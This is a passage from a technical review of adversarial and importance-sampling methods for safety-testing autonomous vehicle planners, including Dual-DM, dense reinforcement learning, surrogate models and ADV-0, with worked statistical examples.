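| 3 | 20 | 4.83% | 16 |

The 267 one-car scenarios alone outnumber the 145 from the social drivers. Much of the gain could therefore come from giving each car a hostile goal and training it against this planner. The count of 147 for the remaining scenarios may overstate the cooperation. Cars in the zone share the reward equally, so a car that happens to be nearby while another closes a gap counts as taking part.

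A positive reward is also weak evidence of an attack. The TTC to the car ahead can fall below 0.5 seconds only if the gap is closing, and the front term of the reward is positive whenever that gap closes, so ordinary traffic would often score above zero just before a crash too. Wu and colleagues did not check this for the other two driver models, because a car without an adversarial mode may be close to the vehicle under test by accident. But the cooperative reward depends only on the cars' positions, so they could have computed it for all three kinds of traffic to get a baseline for accidental squeezing.

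Isolating the effect of cooperation would require training a version in which only one car at a time can become adversarial, and comparing it with the full model. Nie and colleagues' paired attackers put more pressure on the planner than single ones did, so cooperation probably helps Dual-DM too, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Patterns and complexity

To measure diversity, Wu and colleagues divided the zone into ten areas, one ahead and one behind in each of its five lanes. A position pattern is the set of areas the cars occupy when they begin to earn a positive cooperative reward. The two-car scenarios produced 23 patterns, while ten areas allow 45 pairs of different areas. The 20 three-car scenarios produced 16 patterns. Since most of these scenarios produced a new pattern, a longer test would probably have found many more.

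These patterns describe where an attack begins but not what the planner did wrong. A planner that changes lane without checking for a neighbouring vehicle could fail the same way in all 39 patterns. To count the separate defects the test exposed, a developer would have to group the scenarios by the planner's mistake.

The complexity score combines the positions of nearby cars with their actions:

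$$C = \frac{1}{3}\left(-\sum_{j=1}^{8} p_j \log_2 p_j\right)\frac{n_{act}}{N}$$

Wu and colleagues divide the space around the vehicle under test into eight areas, and *p_j* is the share of the *N* nearby cars that are in area *j*. The term in brackets is the entropy of the cars' positions, which measures how spread out they are. Its maximum is 3, when the cars are spread evenly over all eight areas. If all the cars are in one area, the entropy is 0, and Wu and colleagues use 0.5 instead. The last factor is the share of cars that change lane, or that accelerate or brake at 4 metres per second squared or more. With three cars in three different areas, two of which count towards that share, the score is 1.585 × 2/3 ÷ 3, or 0.35.

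Dual-DM's average of 0.45 is 12.5% above the social drivers' and 32% above the Nilsson drivers', but much of that average must come from cars that were not attacking. One car can score at most 0.17, two cars 0.33 and three cars 0.53. If the score covered only the cars taking part in each attack, the mix in the table above would average at most 0.24. The rest comes from other traffic nearby, so a car that isn't attacking can brake hard and make a scenario score as more complex without making it harder for the planner. Wu and colleagues give no spread for the three averages, which makes the small lead over the social drivers hard to judge.

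### Two crashes

Wu and colleagues narrate three encounters in detail, and two of them end in a crash. Lane 1 is the leftmost lane.

The two-car crash begins with the vehicle under test in lane 1 and a faster background car behind it in lane 2. As the faster car catches up, it blocks the vehicle under test from changing lanes to the right. At 1.5 seconds, another background car enters the zone in lane 3. The faster car now moves left into lane 1, in front of the vehicle under test, while the car from lane 3 starts moving into the space it left in lane 2. The vehicle under test tries to avoid the car in front by changing to lane 2 as well. By 3 seconds, the car from lane 3 has crossed the lane marking, but the vehicle under test continues its lane change and the two collide.

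Both cars were heading for the same empty space from opposite sides. Dual-DM penalises unsafe lane changes only when another vehicle is already in the target lane within 10 metres, so the penalty does little to discourage this kind of conflict. Still, the planner continued after the other car had crossed the line. An engineer could work on that, and an obvious first step would be to track the sideways movement of cars two lanes away.

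In the three-car crash, the vehicle under test is in lane 2. Two background cars approach fast from behind, one in lane 1 and one in lane 3, closing off the space on each side. A third is further ahead in lane 1. At 2.5 seconds, it moves right, into lane 2, directly in front of the vehicle under test, which responds by starting a lane change to the left. At 3 seconds the vehicle under test is clearly changing lanes, but the fast car in lane 1 is now less than 5 metres behind it and then hits it from behind.

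### Who was at fault in the three-car crash?

Wu and colleagues attribute the collision to the planner. At 3 seconds, the time to collision (TTC) for the car behind was below 1 second, and they consider it practically impossible for that car to avoid the collision. A driver who changes lanes normally has to give way to traffic already in the new lane, so it is reasonable to suspect the planner caused it.

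The figures they give do not rule out braking by the car behind, however. If the gap is *d* and the time-to-collision is *T*, the closing speed is *d*/*T*, and a driver who reacts at once must brake at

$$a = \frac{(d/T)^2}{2d} = \frac{d}{2T^2}$$

With a gap of 5 metres and a TTC of 1 second, avoiding the crash takes a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, which is moderate braking. With a TTC of 0.5 seconds, it takes 10 metres per second squared, which few cars can manage. Wu and colleagues give only the upper limits, "less than 5m" and "below 1 second", so the crash could be at either end of this range. A human driver who needs a second to react would have hit the vehicle in both cases. But the simulation advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, and a Dual-DM car that can choose a new action at every step might have had time to brake.

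A more important problem is that Wu and colleagues say the cut-in "forces" the planner into an evasive lane change, but then call that lane change "reckless". If braking in lane 2 would have kept the vehicle clear of the car in front, the planner chose badly. If the cut-in left too little room to brake, the vehicle would have crashed whether it swerved or stayed, and the planner's choice matters much less. Wu and colleagues do not report the distance and speed difference at 2.5 seconds, which are needed to tell which case applies.

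A rerun of the three-car crash could show whether the SUT was to blame. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) keep the adversary's movements fixed, replace the SUT with a model of a careful and competent driver, and blame the SUT only if that driver avoids the crash. Their main reference driver follows the recorded path and changes only its speed. That would not be enough here, because the recorded path includes the lane change. The tester would need a reference driver that can stay in lane 2 and brake there.

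Wu and colleagues discuss fault only for the crashes they describe individually. They do not estimate how many of the 206 crashes a better planner would have avoided, so 206 is an upper limit on the number that expose a fault in the tested planner.

### How human the traffic is

To measure fidelity, Wu and colleagues compared the Dual-DM traffic with HighD, a set of German highway recordings that was also used to adjust the *CHARMS* drivers. The Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.0074 for vehicle speed and 0.1323 for TTC at lane changes. Both are below 0.15, which they equate with 85% similarity.

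Subtracting a divergence from 1 does not give a percentage of similarity, and the result depends on the base of the logarithm. The largest possible divergence is 1 with base 2 and about 0.693 with natural logarithms. Wu and colleagues specify base 2 in their complexity formula but give no base in their divergence formula. If they used base 2 there too, 0.1323 is 13% of the maximum, which would make the lane changes "87% similar". If they used natural logarithms, it is 19% of the maximum, and the same calculation gives 81%, which is below the similarity they claim.

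Even on the more favourable scale, the lane-change figure is compatible with simulated lane changes being much more dangerous than human ones. Suppose 5% of human lane changes, but 38% of simulated ones, begin with a TTC below some danger limit. If we count only whether each lane change is below that limit, the base-2 divergence is 0.129, or "87% similar".

The comparison also covers all the background traffic, and most of those cars are in normal mode at any given moment. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the comparison is still meaningful for the traffic as a whole. That is true, but the doubt is about the realism of the cars that cause the crashes. If one car in fifteen drove in a way that no human ever does, and the other fourteen matched human drivers exactly, the divergence would be only 0.034 to base 2, or "97% similar". A more useful test would compare only the cars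 in the zone with recorded cars that were equally close to another vehicle.

Wu and colleagues relied on earlier studies for the fidelity of the other two driver models rather than measuring it again. Ma and colleagues had also reported more than 85% similarity for the social drivers. These results cannot show that Dual-DM gained efficiency without losing fidelity, because either model could be the more realistic one when both figures are given only as "more than 85%".

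### Tests on other planners

The social drivers had faced three SUTs, but Wu and colleagues left tests of Dual-DM on more advanced and widely used driving systems, and on more varied roads, to future work. They do not appear to have published either test by December 2026. The group's 2026 journal article on accelerated testing, *Make Full Use of Testing Information*, first appeared as a preprint in January 2025, seven months before the Dual-DM paper. Nie and colleagues' work also comes partly from Tongji University and covers seven planners, but it has different authors and uses a different adversary.

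For a second test, the group could start with another simple planner instead of an advanced driving system, running it against the frozen Dual-DM cars and then against retrained ones. They could also include a one-car version in the same experiment to measure what the cooperation contributes.

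## Dense reinforcement learning: rare attacks that preserve the crash-rate estimate

Dual-DM's background cars made the planner crash in 41% of runs, but that figure does not measure how often the planner would crash among ordinary drivers. Researchers at the University of Michigan have built adversarial traffic that lets testers estimate that rate. Its background cars drive like people nearly all the time and attack only at selected moments. The simulator records how much it raised the probability of each attack, and testers use those records to correct for the added attacks when they estimate the ordinary crash rate.

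The direct way to find that rate is to simulate ordinary traffic, count the crashes and divide by the number of runs. The Michigan group accepts an estimate when its relative half-width is 0.3, meaning that half the width of the confidence interval is 30% of the estimate. For a rare crash with probability *p* per run and a 90% confidence interval, the required number of runs is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645}{0.3}\right)^2 \frac{1}{p} \approx \frac{30}{p}$$

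where 1.645 is the number of standard errors on each side of the interval. The tester therefore needs about 30 crashes. If the car crashes once in 6.3 million runs, that takes about 190 million runs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a statistical method that makes a rare event common and then corrects the count. Let *x* stand for everything the background cars do in one run. It has probability *P*(*x*) in ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) in the altered traffic. If *A* is a crash, then

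$$P(A) = \sum_x P(A \mid x)\,P(x) = \sum_x P(A \mid x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)$$

The second step only multiplies and divides by *q*(*x*), but it turns the crash rate into an average over runs from the altered traffic. A tester can therefore run the altered traffic *n* times and count each crash as *W* = *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1:

$$P(A) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}_A(x_i)\,W(x_i)$$

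The indicator 𝕀 is 1 if run *i* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that a background car makes a dangerous cut-in with probability 0.0001 per run, that half of these cut-ins cause a crash, and that nothing else causes one. The tester raises the probability of the cut-in to 0.1. The table shows what to expect from 10,000 runs.

| | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 1 | 1,000 |
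| Crashes | 0.5 | 500 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 |
| Weighted crashes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimated crash rate per run | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Both columns give the same rate, but estimating it to a relative half-width of 0.3 takes about 600,000 runs in ordinary traffic and about 570 in the altered traffic.

The weighted estimate is unbiased (right on average over many repetitions) as long as the altered traffic can still produce every run that might end in a crash. A single test can still be badly wrong. Suppose that sudden braking by the car ahead is just as rare and as dangerous as the cut-in, but the tester overlooks it and leaves it rare. The true crash rate is now 0.0001. About 97% of 570-run tests will contain no braking crash and give an estimate of roughly 0.00005, half the true rate. The other 3% will contain one, with a weight slightly above 1, and give an estimate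 of about 0.002, which is 20 times too high.

### Altering a few cars at a few moments

A run contains many decisions by many cars, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them:

$$W(x) = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here *u_k* is the set of actions the background cars take at step *k*, and *s_k* is the state of the traffic. If the tester alters every decision, a few runs end up with enormous weights and most with tiny ones, so the estimate jumps about. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, cite a lower limit on this variation:

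$$\sigma^2 \ge P(A)^2\left(e^{D_{KL}(q^* \parallel q)} - 1\right)$$

The ideal distribution *q\** would give the exact crash rate on every run. Its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the tester's *q* grows roughly in proportion to the number of altered decisions, so the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with that number. If each altered decision adds 0.1 to the divergence, a tester who alters ten decisions needs at least 52 runs, and one who alters 100 needs at least about 660,000.

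Feng and colleagues avoid this by leaving almost every decision unchanged. An unchanged decision has a ratio of 1, so it adds nothing to the variation. This works because most crashes depend on a few cars during a short period. In the United States in 2018, crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal motor vehicle crash injuries.

They call the result the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment. At each step, the program gives every possible manoeuvre *u* by background car *i* a criticality:

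$$V(u \mid s) = P(u \mid s)\,P(A_i \mid s,u)$$

This is how often human drivers make the manoeuvre, multiplied by the probability that it leads to a crash between car *i* and the vehicle under test. A manoeuvre that is deadly but that nobody makes has a criticality of zero, and so does a common one that causes no danger. The program adds up each car's criticalities to get a total *C*. If any total is above a threshold, the car with the highest becomes the "principal other vehicle" for that step, and only its probabilities change:

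$$q(u \mid s) = \varepsilon P(u \mid s) + (1-\varepsilon)\frac{V(u \mid s)}{C}$$

With ε = 0.5, the car behaves naturally half the time and picks its action by criticality the other half. In this invented example, the car has three choices.

| Manoeuvre | Natural probability | Chance of a crash | Share of criticality | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 2 |
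| Brake hard | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1/6 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| Cut in | 0.001 | 0.05 | 5/6 | 0.417 | 0.0024 |

The natural part of the mixture keeps every human manoeuvre possible, so the estimate stays unbiased. Without it, a manoeuvre that the program wrongly rated as harmless would never occur at an altered step, and the test would miss any crash it caused. The natural part also limits the weight from any one altered step to 1/ε, which is 2 here.

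In the 2021 experiments, the program altered an average of 6.51 manoeuvres by nearby cars per mile when testing one vehicle and 5.43 when testing another, about 1.7% and 1.5% of those cars' manoeuvres. Dual-DM, by contrast, makes every car in its zone adversarial and does not record how much the training changed each action's probability, so its crashes cannot be weighted to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

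### Surrogate models

The chance of a crash in that formula depends on how the SUT will respond, which an outside tester does not know. Feng and colleagues use a surrogate model, a simpler driver that stands in for the SUT while the program calculates criticality. Theirs combines the Intelligent Driver Model with a randomised version of MOBIL, a standard formula for deciding when to change lane. The program considers each action *u₀* the surrogate might take and averages the danger:

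$$P(A_i \mid s,u) \approx \sum_{u_0} P_{sur}(u_0 \mid s)\,P_{sur}(A_i \mid s,u,u_0)$$

Reinforcement learning estimated the crash probabilities for cars in the same lane in about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. The program treats other situations as combinations of same-lane situations. For example, if a background car might cut in, the program looks up the danger of the car-following situation that would result.

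The surrogate only helps decide which manoeuvres to make more common. The actual SUT drives in every test, and the weights depend only on the background cars' probabilities. A poor surrogate therefore wastes runs but, in theory, does not bias the estimate.

Feng and colleagues tested two vehicles on 400-metre highway runs. The first was built from the same formulas as the surrogate, and estimating its crash rate took 87,400 runs instead of 43.9 million, about 500 times fewer. The second was driven by a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and its estimate took 23,200 runs instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. A surrogate can therefore be useful without closely copying the SUT. The estimates correspond to one accident every 513,000 miles for the first vehicle and every 1.54 million miles for the second. Human drivers on American highways average one every 479,000 miles.

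A badly chosen surrogate can still ruin a test. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) used a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the vehicle under test in an overtaking scenario. The surrogate avoided crashes that the tested vehicle would have had, so the program did not make the manoeuvres that lead to those crashes more common. Its crash-rate estimate did not converge to the rate measured in ordinary traffic. The overlooked braking in the earlier example has the same effect.

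They then combined a normal, an aggressive and a cautious surrogate in equal parts. This mix gave the correct crash rate for all three vehicles they tested, with 27 to 36 times fewer runs than ordinary traffic. When they adjusted the mix to each vehicle during testing, they needed 43 to 46 times fewer runs. This is far below the thousandfold reductions in other experiments, although the scenario also differed. For one vehicle, even the adjusted mix needed 2.78 million runs.

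More recently, researchers have tried to correct the surrogate as results come in. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) start with a neural network that predicts which starting states will lead to failure, then retrain it after every 5,000 tests of the actual system. They used average precision, a score from 0 to 1, to measure how well the network separated failures from successes. In a simulated navigation task, the score rose from 0.119 to 0.592 over 150,000 tests. It rose less in a pursuit game, from 0.081 to 0.156, and in a two-legged walking task, from 0.182 to 0.267.

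With fewer tests, the method instead adjusted the mix of three ready-made predictors. After 10,000 tests, this worked better than retraining a single network in all three tasks. But one of the predictors was built from data on the system under test, so the method partly had to identify the right predictor among the three. An outside tester would rarely have such a predictor, and none of the tasks involved driving.

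### Dropping the uncritical moments

A fixed formula sets how strongly the 2021 environment favours an attack. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a neural network to set this instead, so that the method could handle longer trips and more complex roads. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked poorly because crashes are so rare that nearly all the training data come from moments when a background car's actions don't affect safety.

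Their remedy, dense reinforcement learning, removes those moments from the training data. They use a policy-gradient algorithm, which makes an action more or less likely according to the return that followed it. At each step, the algorithm estimates the direction in which to change the network as

$$\hat{q}(s,a)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

where *q̂*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated return after action *a* in state *s*, and ∇π is the direction that makes the action more likely. A state is uncritical if every action in it has the same expected return *v*(*s*). Averaged over all the actions the policy might choose, the estimate for such a state is

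$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,v(s)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = v(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = v(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely, and the changes cancel. An uncritical state therefore has no average effect on the network. But each sample still shifts the network in a random direction, and millions of these shifts can drown out the few useful ones. Removing these states reduces the noise without changing the average direction of learning.

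Nobody knows exactly which states are uncritical, so Feng and colleagues use the criticality measure again and keep the states in which a crash seems possible within about a second. The program then joins these states as though each directly followed the last. In one of their simulated crashes, a car on the front right cuts in and makes the vehicle under test brake. After 28 uncritical steps, or 2.8 seconds, a car from behind uses the opening to change lane, and a crash follows. In the edited data, the cut-in and the lane change are neighbouring steps, so the learning algorithm can pass information about the crash directly between them instead of through 28 unreliable estimates.

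The 2023 paper first tests this on a simpler problem than estimating a crash rate. One network controlled the eight cars nearest to the vehicle under test on a three-lane highway and was trained to cause as many crashes as possible. Every 0.1 seconds, each car could change lane in either direction or choose one of 31 accelerations, so the eight cars had 33⁸, or about 1.4 trillion, combinations of actions. The reward was 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise, like the crash-only rewards of earlier adversaries.

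Dense training discarded 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all steps, but otherwise used the same algorithm and settings as ordinary training. Ordinary training made no progress from the start, while with dense training the adversarial drivers learned to crash the vehicle much more often. In some crashes, several cars surrounded the vehicle, although the reward had no term for cooperation.

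Feng and colleagues calculate that discarding 99.3% of steps also removes about 99.3% of the variance in the learning signal. They assume that critical and uncritical steps are equally noisy, which they consider reasonable early in training, when the network's estimates are still random.

### A reward for a steady estimate

A network that causes as many crashes as possible is not the best one for measuring how often they happen. It might concentrate on one easy kind of crash and neglect the others. Feng and colleagues therefore reward the network for reducing the variance of the weighted estimate:

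$$\sigma_q^2 = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\mathbb{I}_A(x)\,W_q(x)^2\right] - P(A)^2$$

The last term does not depend on the network, so training can reduce the variance only through the first. A crash has a small weight, and so adds little to the variance, if the altered traffic produces it much more often than ordinary traffic does.

For this task, the network outputs a single number, the probability that the most critical car attacks at that moment. The criticality measure still chooses the car and the manoeuvre. During training, however, the cars follow a fixed "behaviour policy" *b*, which makes an attack with probability 0.01 at each critical moment and otherwise drives naturally. Training that collects data with a different policy from the one it is improving is called off-policy. Converting the variance into an average over runs from *b* gives the reward

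$$r(x) = -\mathbb{I}_A(x)\,W_\pi(x)\,W_b(x)$$

where *W_π* is the weight of the run under the network's policy and *W_b* its weight under the fixed one. The reward is 0 if there is no crash and negative if there is one, with a larger penalty for crashes that the network makes too rare.

This would act as a reward for avoiding crashes if the network collected its own data. Suppose cut-ins and sudden braking each have a natural probability of 0.0001, and each causes a crash half the time. The network has made cut-ins common but reduced the probability of braking to 0.00001. A braking crash now has a weight of 10, so each one would add 10², or 100, to the penalty. But a batch of 10,000 training runs contains only 0.05 such crashes on average. About 95% of batches contain none, and in those the network appears to be doing very well.

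If the behaviour policy instead makes the car brake with probability 0.01, the same number of runs contains about 50 braking crashes, each with a penalty of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The expected total penalty is 5 in both cases, but nearly every off-policy training batch now contains a braking crash, so training raises the probability of braking.

Feng and colleagues trained the cars both on-policy, where the network collects its own data, and with a fixed behaviour policy. With on-policy training, the cars caused more and more crashes during training, but tests in the resulting traffic underestimated the crash rate. With the fixed behaviour policy, the estimate agreed with the one from ordinary traffic. Someone who compared the two versions by the number of crashes during training would have chosen the wrong one.

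### How much testing it saves

The basic test used 400-metre runs on a two-lane highway. Reaching the required precision took 190 million runs with ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 with traffic trained by dense reinforcement learning, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar on most of the other roads.

| Road | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs in dense-trained traffic | Saving |
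|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

On the short highway, the trained network needed 91,000 runs, slightly more than the 87,400 the 2021 method needed for its first vehicle, although the two studies used different traffic and baselines. The stronger reason to train a network is that it also worked on 25-kilometre trips and at a busy roundabout.

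These figures cover only test runs. Training used 500 processor cores, and each round collected 60,000 time steps. A developer who tests one vehicle once should add this computation to the 91,000 runs, but one who tests many vehicles can spread it across them. Feng and colleagues ran a second driving model in the same traffic without retraining and again got an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster. The weights stay valid for any SUT, and a poor match mostly means more runs are needed.

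The weighting also has to correct for a large difference in crash rates. In the basic test, the vehicle crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs in the trained traffic, compared with 1.58 of every 10 million in ordinary traffic. The average weight of a crash was therefore about 1/20,000. After weighting, the total crash rate and the rates for different types of crash matched those in ordinary traffic.

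The match is less certain for individual crash types than for the total. The comparison used 234 million runs in ordinary traffic, which would contain only about 37 crashes at the measured rate. With only a handful of crashes of each type, the two methods could differ considerably on a rare type without anyone noticing. The trained traffic produced about 10,000 crashes in 3.15 million runs, but those crashes cannot make the ordinary-traffic benchmark more precise.

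### A real car among virtual ones

Feng and colleagues also put a real car in the trained traffic. They fitted a Lincoln MKZ with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and drove it on two closed tracks in Michigan, a four-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and an urban course at Mcity, the university's test facility. All the other cars were virtual. A simulator controlled them and exchanged positions with the Lincoln by radio, so the real and virtual cars could react to each other. The average delay was 33 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels a little under a metre.

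The crash-rate estimate reached the required precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 at Mcity. Reaching it in ordinary traffic would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests, more than 100,000 times as many. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports a 99.99% cut in test miles. That is a factor of 10,000, between the results from simulation and those from the tracks.

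The track figures need more caution than the simulated ones. Even after the thousandfold reduction, the full traffic model would have required around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. Feng and colleagues therefore used a simpler model based on randomised versions of the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL, and the resulting crash rates apply to that simplified traffic. Nobody could check them by ordinary testing, because that would take 25 million laps of a four-kilometre track, or 100 million kilometres.

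The simulator gave the Lincoln the exact positions of the virtual cars, so it did not have to detect them with its cameras or lidar. The researchers could also draw the virtual cars into the camera image, but the crash-rate tests did not depend on Autoware recognising them. Testing on tracks added a real vehicle's steering, braking and delays, which a simulator may model badly.

### The rate is only as good as the traffic model

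"Unbiased" here means that the weighted estimate equals, on average, the crash rate in the simulated ordinary traffic. If that traffic differs from real driving, the estimate can be wrong. In the cut-in example, suppose real drivers cut in with probability 0.0002, but the traffic model uses 0.0001. The true crash rate is then 0.0001, but the estimate will be 0.00005 however many runs the tester adds.

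Feng and colleagues built the 2021 traffic model from two large collections of recorded driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They kept only highway driving in daylight on dry roads, at speeds between 20 and 40 metres per second, so their crash rates do not cover rain, darkness or city streets. The selected data had more than 186 million records but only about 14,000 lane changes, from which they had to estimate the probability of a lane change for many combinations of distance and speed. A dangerous manoeuvre that no recorded driver made gets a probability of zero, so the adversary never tries it.

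The model also assumes that background drivers choose their actions independently at each step, but real drivers who see the same obstacle may all brake at once. Feng and colleagues checked the simulated traffic over about 20,000 kilometres and found that speeds and gaps closely matched the recordings. But human drivers on American highways average about 770,000 kilometres between accidents, so the simulation was too short to show whether the simulated drivers crashed as often as real ones.

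The group's later paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), addresses this problem by adding human error to the traffic. Each simulated driver has a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours, which can lead to a dangerous cut-in or a car running a red light. An optimisation program compares the resulting crashes with official statistics for each type of crash, then raises or lowers the probability of each kind of error by at most a factor of two. The simulation and adjustment repeat until the simulated crashes match the statistics.

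The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. The model was tuned to match the real crash rate, so this agreement is not independent evidence that the model is right. The simulated drivers could also match that rate while making different mistakes from real drivers in the seconds before a crash. Even so, matching the rate removes an error that would otherwise carry into every estimate.

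The newer environment's method for setting the probability of an attack is less clear. *TeraSim* (2025), which presents the group's simulator, describes using dense reinforcement learning to adjust how often dangerous behaviour occurs. Liu and colleagues instead give a formula based on criticality, with a model of human driving as the surrogate. The printed formula takes probabilities that already add up to 1 and multiplies them by 3,000, so it cannot be the exact rule the program uses.

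*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this traffic to test Autoware.Universe, a newer version of the software, in a simulated copy of Mcity. From about 3,500 laps, it estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. As in the 2023 track tests, the software received the exact positions of other vehicles, so the estimate doesn't include crashes caused by errors in detecting them.

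Some of the failures suggest specific fixes. At a small roundabout, Autoware would replan its path around a car that had edged in, then get stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, which a scripted test could easily miss. The developers fixed the problem after the group reported it. At a junction, Autoware stopped for a car on the crossing road that was facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic signals. It also tended to slow for cars forcing their way into a roundabout only once they were already in its path.

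The testers did not need importance sampling to measure a crash rate this high. Observing thirty crashes would take about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving, compared with about 10 million for a car that drives as safely as a person.

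## ADV-0: an adversary and a driving policy trained in turns

When the driving software is a learned policy, developers can train it on the failures an adversary causes instead of fixing each fault by hand. The improved policy then fails in other situations, so the adversary has to be retrained. ADV-0, a training method from 2026, alternates between training the adversary and training the policy over a million simulation steps.

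### The min-max game

Let π_θ be the driving policy, with network weights θ, and let ψ be the adversary's weights. Traffic that contains this adversary has transition probabilities *P_ψ*. The aim is

$$\max_\theta \min_{\psi \in \Psi} J(\pi_\theta, P_\psi)$$

where *J* is the driving policy's expected discounted return. The inner part finds the adversary that gives a policy its lowest return, and the outer part finds the policy whose lowest return is highest. The set Ψ limits the adversary to plausible driving, since no policy could cope with cars that ram it from every side. The adversary gains exactly what the driving policy loses, so this is a zero-sum game.

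In an invented example, the driving policy can leave a long or a short gap to the car ahead, and the adversary can cut in or brake hard. The table gives the driving policy's return.

| | Adversary cuts in | Adversary brakes hard |
|---|---|---|
| Long gap | 2 | 8 |
| Short gap | 7 | 1 |

Suppose the policy starts with the long gap. The adversary learns to cut in, the policy learns to switch to the short gap, the adversary learns to brake, and the policy returns to the long gap, even though each side has improved against the other's latest version at every step. The solution is for the policy to choose each gap half the time, which gives an expected return of 4.5 against either attack, more than any other mixture guarantees. If the policy does this and the adversary cuts in 7 times out of 12, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

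### Two earlier methods

The planner that Wu and colleagues tested treats driving as a Stackelberg game. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to training in *Stackelberg Driver Model for Continual Policy Improvement in Scenario-Based Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving*. Their driving policy is the leader and the background cars are the followers, and each update to the policy includes an estimate of how those cars would adapt. The background cars earn the negative of the driving policy's reward, with penalties for hitting one another and for making the traffic too hard to learn from.

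In tests with five background cars, the policy's earlier version crashed in 33.2% of runs and the trained version in 13.4%. But in ordinary simulated traffic, the trained policy crashed slightly more often (15.7%) than one trained only in that traffic (12.4%). A simpler method, in which the two sides took turns without a leader, produced a policy with a crash rate of only 4.87% against its own adversaries. This doesn't show that the policy was safer, because those background cars hit each other in 95.1% of runs, ending the run before they could threaten the tested car. The same happened in 68.6% of runs with the leader-follower version.

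Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, used a simpler adversary. They took 500 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, and loaded them into a simulator called MetaDrive. In each scene, a pretrained network called DenseTNT predicts 32 paths that one background car might take over the last eight seconds. The program compares each path with the driving policy's last five runs in that scene and calculates a score:

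$$S_i = P_i \sum_{j=1}^{5} p_j\, c_{ij}$$

Here *P_i* is DenseTNT's probability for path *i*, and *p_j* is the probability that the policy drives as it did in run *j*. The term *c_ij* is 0.99^*k* if the two cars collide at step *k*, and 0 otherwise. The background car takes the path with the highest score. For example, if *p_j* is 1/5 for each of five runs and we ignore the time factor, a path with probability 0.10 that leads to a collision in two runs scores 0.04. CAT picks it over a path with probability 0.02 that leads to a collision in all five, which scores 0.02.

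A policy trained this way crashed in 13.4% of unaltered test scenes and 28.2% of attacked ones, compared with 19.9% and 43.3% for a policy trained on replayed recordings. Training on attacks prepared in advance against the recorded drivers helped less, with crash rates of 17.2% and 37.0%, so aiming the attacks at the policy's current behaviour was useful. But because DenseTNT itself never changes, the failures that remain as the policy improves may require paths to which DenseTNT gives such low probability that they seldom appear among the 32.

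### How ADV-0 chooses an attack

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), from researchers in Hong Kong, Shanghai and Montreal, presents ADV-0 as a solution to this problem. The method uses the same dataset, simulator and pretrained network as CAT, but the network that generates the paths also learns. Training repeats these steps:

1. The generator proposes 32 paths for one background car in a recorded scene.
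2. The program estimates the driving policy's return against each path, using the policy's last five runs in that scene.
3. It picks one path at random, giving higher probabilities to paths with lower estimated returns.
4. At intervals, it pairs up proposed paths and trains the generator to favour the path with the lower estimated return in each pair.
5. The driving policy drives through the scene while the background car follows the chosen path, and then learns from the result.

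The driving policy gets five updates for every update of the generator. Developers can use any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for step 5.

The estimate in step 2 saves a great deal of simulation because the program just lays each proposed path over the five recorded runs and checks whether the cars' outlines overlap. A run earns 1 point per metre of progress and 10 for reaching the destination, and it loses 10 for a collision or for leaving the road. Suppose each recorded run covers 50 metres and reaches the destination, for a return of 60. If a proposed path causes a collision after 20 metres, that run's return falls to 20 − 10 = 10. A path that causes such a collision in three of the five runs has an estimated return of (3 × 10 + 2 × 60)/5 = 30.

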